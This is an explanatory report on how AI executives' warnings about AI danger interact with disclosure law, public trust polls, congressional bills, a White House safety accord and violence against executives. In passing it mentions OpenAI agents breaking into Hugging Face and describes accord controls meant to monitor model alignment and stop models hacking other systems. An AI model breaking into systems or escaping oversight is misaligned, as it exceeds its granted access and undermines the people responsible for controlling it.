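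An investigation isn't a finding that anyone lied. The FTC's case would be easiest to make if a company had promised customers a specific safeguard and not provided it. The agency would have a weak case against a leader's prediction that AI could escape human control, because the prediction is an opinion about the future and part of a political debate, which the US Constitution strongly protects. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose an order and seek a fine if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order that settled earlier complaints about its privacy promises.

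Political debate can be hard to distinguish from a sales pitch. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that letters and press releases in which Nike had defended conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so a consumer could sue Nike if they were false. An AI company's essay about how carefully it trains its models is much like those letters.

### More accurate, or quieter?

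Nike cited the ruling when it declined to publish its next corporate responsibility report, and it did not publish another until 2005, after it had settled the case. The 2005 report was unusually frank and listed the factories that made Nike's products.

In *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 class actions against American companies over their disclosures. They also found that companies gave investors less information after being sued. The companies apparently learned to make fewer statements rather than more careful ones.

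Legal exposure probably discourages statements that outsiders could check, but not sweeping ones. A lawyer would worry more about a sentence such as "we monitor every model during testing", which someone could prove false, than about a forecast. Amodei wrote more essays as Anthropic's legal exposure grew, which is consistent with this because they consist largely of forecasts, arguments and policy proposals that carry little legal risk.

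It also discourages reassurance more than alarm. Investors sue when a company calls its product safe, something goes wrong and the shares fall. Hardly anyone has a reason to sue over a predicted disaster that never came, so general warnings carry little legal risk. The risk of a lawsuit gives a leader's specific reassurances some extra credibility, at least when a court could test them.

Saying nothing is usually the safest choice legally. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over lies and half-truths, but not over a company simply saying nothing. A law against false statements therefore works better when the law also requires companies to speak. SB 53 requires a company to publish its safety framework and forbids it from misleading anyone about whether it follows that framework, with a defence for honest and reasonable mistakes. This should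 lead to more accurate statements and less silence than lawsuits alone, although $1 million is a small penalty for a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI.

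## How have the public and governments responded?

### Trust in the people giving the warnings

Few Americans trust AI companies or the people who run them. The largest survey on the subject comes from one of those companies, Anthropic (2026), which had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. Twenty percent trusted the federal government and 43 percent trusted independent experts.

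The other 85 percent includes people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so not all of them distrust the companies. Anthropic's announcement also paraphrases the question, and the wording can shift answers about trust by several points. The low ranking is more reliable than the exact figure. Anthropic had no obvious reason to make its industry look bad, although the result supports its case for regulation.

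In August 2026 CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab published a poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 on whether they trusted nine industry leaders to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each of them (Euronews, 2026). Distrust was lowest for Nadella, at 65 percent, and highest for Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, at 81 percent. According to Gizmodo, about 70 percent distrusted Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk, and about 75 percent distrusted Pichai and Amodei. News outlets disagree about Altman. Gizmodo also put distrust of him at about 75 percent, but TechSpot reported that 31 percent trusted him, the second-best result of the nine.

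Warning the public doesn't seem to have earned Amodei much trust, since he did slightly worse than Huang and Zuckerberg, who dismiss such warnings. The gap is only about five points between rounded figures, so it may mean nothing. The poll also seems to have had no option for people without an opinion, since the 65 percent who didn't trust Nadella and the 35 percent who did add up to 100, so even people who had never heard of Amodei would have had to choose.

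Anthropic has a better reputation than its leader's score suggests. It ranked 15th among the 100 most visible brands in the United States in a poll that Axios (2026) published in May. That poll asked about companies, not individuals, and the two results are compatible if people like the company's product but don't trust its leader.

*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a Gallup survey with Bentley University, found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. The question covered businesses in general, including banks and supermarkets that use AI, so the 27 percent isn't comparable to Anthropic's 15 percent.

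### What polls show about concern

Americans are also worried about AI itself. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites that poll and compares five surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views.

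Executives' statements may have affected public attitudes to AI, but Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults can't show whether they did. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), which covered the survey, went further and claimed that alarming headlines and predictions of mass job losses were "clearly influencing the bad vibes".

To find out whether a warning caused concern, a researcher has to compare people who heard it with similar people who didn't. A national poll includes both groups but doesn't separate them. Asking people whether they had read Amodei's essays wouldn't help much, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read them. If concern rises between polls taken before and after a warning, the rise may have other causes. In the summer of 2026, people also heard about hacked computers, new data centres and a poor job market for graduates. Leaders may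 also talk more about danger because they can see that voters are worried, in which case the concern causes the warnings.

US public opinion has only partly matched the tone of AI company leaders, who sounded alarmed in 2023, hopeful in 2024 and 2025, and alarmed again in 2026. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fit this pattern, at 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, however, the share was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. It rose nine points between 2024 and 2025, when most leaders were talking about benefits, so something else probably caused that rise.

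In the same survey, 79 percent of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. But 75 percent had already expected this in Gallup's surveys before 2025, so Amodei's May 2025 warning about entry-level jobs can explain little of how common this view is. His warning may have convinced people that the losses would be larger or come sooner, but Gallup didn't ask about that.

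Concern about extinction is harder to trace. In Anthropic's survey, which preceded all of the 2026 warnings, Americans cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Comparing this result with Quinnipiac's 73 percent can't show whether fear of losing control then grew, because the questions are too different. Anthropic gave people a list of 20 harms and asked which ones concerned them personally, while Quinnipiac asked directly about human survival, which tends to produce a higher number.

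People also dislike AI for reasons unrelated to executives' statements. Common Dreams (2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which more than 60 percent of Americans opposed building AI facilities in their area. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* argued that worries about jobs, power bills and data centres had turned Americans against AI long before most of them heard anyone discuss extinction.

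### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. But the experiments did not vary who delivered the message. No published randomised experiment seems to have tested whether the same AI warning works better from a chief executive, a departing employee or a professor. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing several thousand people an identical paragraph and changing only the name and job printed under it.

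In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested whether trust in a source affects how persuasive it is. They gave Yale students articles on four topics, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, and told some that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Across the four topics, a net 23 percent of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, and 6.6 percent when they didn't. Four weeks later most of the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument better than who had made it. If AI warnings work similarly, distrust of executives weakens a warning at first but matters less over time.

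A distrusted speaker can also persuade people by arguing against his own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966) by having students read the opinions of a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker law enforcement, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger enforcement.

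A chief executive who says his own product might be dangerous should also gain credibility, but only if listeners think the warning hurts his interests. Many of them think it is an advertisement.

AI leaders' conduct may also undercut their warnings. In *Statements About Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber described climate experts with different energy habits to people in online surveys. Participants found experts with large carbon footprints less credible and were less willing to follow their advice on saving energy. An executive who warns about superintelligence while racing to build it seems likely to lose credibility in the same way, although advice about people's own electricity use is more personal than a call for regulation.

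### The Coxon resignation

The closest thing to a real-world test came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and a friend of Forlini's who covers arts and culture for local news asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse. X can count the same person more than once, and views don't show whether people changed their minds, but no executive's warning had reached so far beyond people who follow AI.

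Similar statements were already public. Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, Musk had gone as high as 20 percent, and Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios explains that inside an AI company, such a number can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. To other people, it sounds like an aircraft maker giving one-in-ten odds of disaster.

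The shares Coxon gave up may have made people more willing to believe him afterwards, but they can't explain most of the initial spread of his post. He told Axios in a Wednesday interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His situation was close to that of the criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement. But Axios reported that the post already had more than 115 million views by the time he explained this.

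Timing probably explains more of it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave the public a concrete example of AI going wrong. Amodei published his September essay four days after Coxon's post, and it also got an enormous response, including from the president. So a chief executive could attract attention that week, though Coxon may have created some of the audience.

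Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee. Coxon also gave interviews on the day of the post. He wrote it in plain, accusatory language and kept it short enough to fit on a phone screen, whereas Amodei's essays run to thousands of words.

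With so many differences, one case can't show how much the messenger mattered.

Critics mainly complained that Coxon gave no specifics. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and thought such general claims would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of *Puck News* said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing that they had kept from the public. Forlini agreed that Coxon had named no project to stop, no manager who ignored a warning and no law to pass. Coxon mainly appealed to other researchers, asking them to call for different conditions instead of continuing their work because "it's happening anyway".

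These criticisms are fair, but his vagueness may have been useful. Publishing internal documents might have broken the law or a confidentiality agreement. Forlini suggested that a resignation without evidence could also make it easier for other employees to admit their doubts, since they wouldn't need to prove a scandal first. Politicians responded despite the lack of detail.

### Governments in 2023

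Governments responded to executives' warnings in 2023. In May Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. After the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, he assured the public that his government was looking at the issue carefully. In November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration recognising AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Britain also set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models.

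In the United States, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023. His executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The executives deserve only part of the credit for these steps. ChatGPT had already made AI a major political subject, and respected academics were giving the same warnings. But the executives' access to heads of government clearly helped, and Britain acted within months. The British institute has lasted longer than the American order, probably because it has its own staff and budget and successive governments have found it useful.

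### Congress after Coxon

Members of Congress reacted to Coxon within about a day. Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

Most of these politicians already wanted stricter rules. Sanders had previously proposed banning superintelligence, and Lieu's bill was not new. Coxon's post gave them a chance to press their case more than it changed their views. The response of Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, is better evidence of the post's influence. He is one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China in the AI race, yet he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary.

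Congress had still not reached a consensus on an AI law a week after the resignation, and Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Senators from both parties were negotiating a bill in Cruz's committee, and OpenAI was the most supportive company, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

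On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. His bill would have:

- created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls
- given the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release
- required developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger

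Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted a federal law to also deal with the growing number of state laws. He said he was still working on his own catastrophic risk bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) also reported that another Republican, Josh Hawley, had called that day for mandatory testing of models before release.

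A single objection was enough to block Warner's bill, so its failure doesn't show how many senators opposed it. Cruz had expressed alarm on 9 September, but three weeks later he was unwilling to accept the first bill on offer. The warnings had changed politicians' public statements much faster than their willingness to pass legislation.

### The campaign against "doomerism"

Trump responded to Amodei's September essay the day after it appeared, dismissing the safety warnings during a trip to Ireland as the work of "negative" forces (The New Indian Express, *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces*, 2026). On 14 September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as the third time in three days he had pushed back against calls for regulation. By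 the next day he was calling himself "the Hoax Buster", and Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote that he had made the debate starkly personal.

Trump's allies then began criticizing Amodei himself. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort to make him the face of AI "doomerism", a mocking word for the belief that AI will end in catastrophe. Within days he had still dined privately with Trump at the White House, as Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's man of the moment*. On 5 October it became public that Republican senator Bernie Moreno had accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Moreno called his comments "panic-inducing", as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’*.

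Some of the motives are on the record. Trump has said repeatedly that he opposes new AI rules, and he treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. His allies may also have wanted to punish Anthropic for supporting state laws, funding candidates who favour safeguards or clashing with the Department of War, which is plausible but conjecture. Moreno's suggestion that Amodei was thinking of the share sale is also conjecture.

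Attacks like these could make the danger from AI a partisan question, in which case a warning from Amodei would persuade Democrats and repel Republicans. Opinion on regulation hadn't become partisan in this way when Anthropic ran its survey. 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans wanted the government involved in AI's development and regulation. Even after the September attacks, AP-NORC found majorities of both parties worried about the pace of AI. Opinion about the companies is more divided. In the Axios Harris poll, Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation one point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. That gap opened before the dispute over Amodei, so the dispute can't have caused it.

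### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Pichai signed for their companies, and Brockman for OpenAI. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" as the new term for AI, so the accord's title doesn't refer to systems that far exceed human ability.

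Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
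3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Large banks use a similar arrangement of controls, internal checks and audits, so the design is sensible. But a bank also answers to a regulator with legal powers, while under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board.

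The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Roll Call reported that it makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and only leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei regarded the accord as a beginning, but Basu thought Sacks regarded the job as done.

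*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the 2023 commitments to the Biden administration. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. For protecting models against theft, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially about security. Still, voluntary promises seem to produce real but very uneven results, and rules are most needed for the companies most likely to ignore such promises.

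It is hard to say how much the leaders' warnings contributed to the accord, because the summer's security incidents would have put pressure on the White House even if Amodei had said nothing. The accord includes the outside evaluators the leaders called for but not the slower pace, which would have cost the companies more. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders.

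### Fear and fatalism

A warning can do harm even when it is true. It may frighten people who can do nothing about the danger, or persuade them that disaster is inevitable.

Fear usually makes a message more persuasive. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of 27,372 people and found that frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired, and messages worked better if they also told people what they could do. But most of this research concerns dangers such as smoking or unsafe sex, which people can reduce by changing their own habits, unlike the risk of human extinction.

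This makes the lack of specifics in Coxon's post more serious. Readers learned they might die within a few years but were not told what to do about it. Amodei does better in his essays because he proposes laws that a worried voter can support or oppose, though far fewer people read them. A leader who wants to avoid making people feel helpless could say which decisions are still open and who will make them.

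There is little evidence so far that Americans have given up. For 17 of the 20 harms in Anthropic's survey, most people said they were not worried at all. Large majorities also wanted the government to act, which they would have little reason to want if they thought the outcome was fixed. Fatalism may be a bigger problem inside the companies. Coxon appealed to fellow researchers who keep building because they think someone else would if they stopped, a belief their chief executives often repeat.

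### Violence

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, hurting nobody. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document that discussed the danger AI poses to humanity and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, condemned the attack and said he had posted in its online forum.

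If prosecutors are right about the document, fear of extinction was part of his motive. The document can't show who gave him that fear, or whether he would have attacked somebody over another cause if he had never heard of AI. Some commentators blamed the attack on people who predict that AI will kill everyone. They may be right, but millions of people have heard the prediction and almost none have become violent. Altman wrote afterwards that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" and asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric. He was referring to a critical magazine article about himself, not warnings of extinction, and in the same post he called anxiety about AI justified.

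Other violence that month had a different motive or no established motive. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's house and booked them for negligent discharge of a firearm, which is not evidence of a motive related to AI. Earlier that week, somebody had shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". The note suggests a dispute over land and electricity, which would exist even if executives had never mentioned extinction.

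Such violence is too rare for statistics to show whether warnings make it more likely. Leaders can still reduce the risk, while giving up little, by describing the danger accurately and not portraying their rivals as murderers. Politicians could do the same. Murphy's phrase "death machine" was more inflammatory than anything in Amodei's September essay, and Murphy was relaying the warning to a much less specialised audience.
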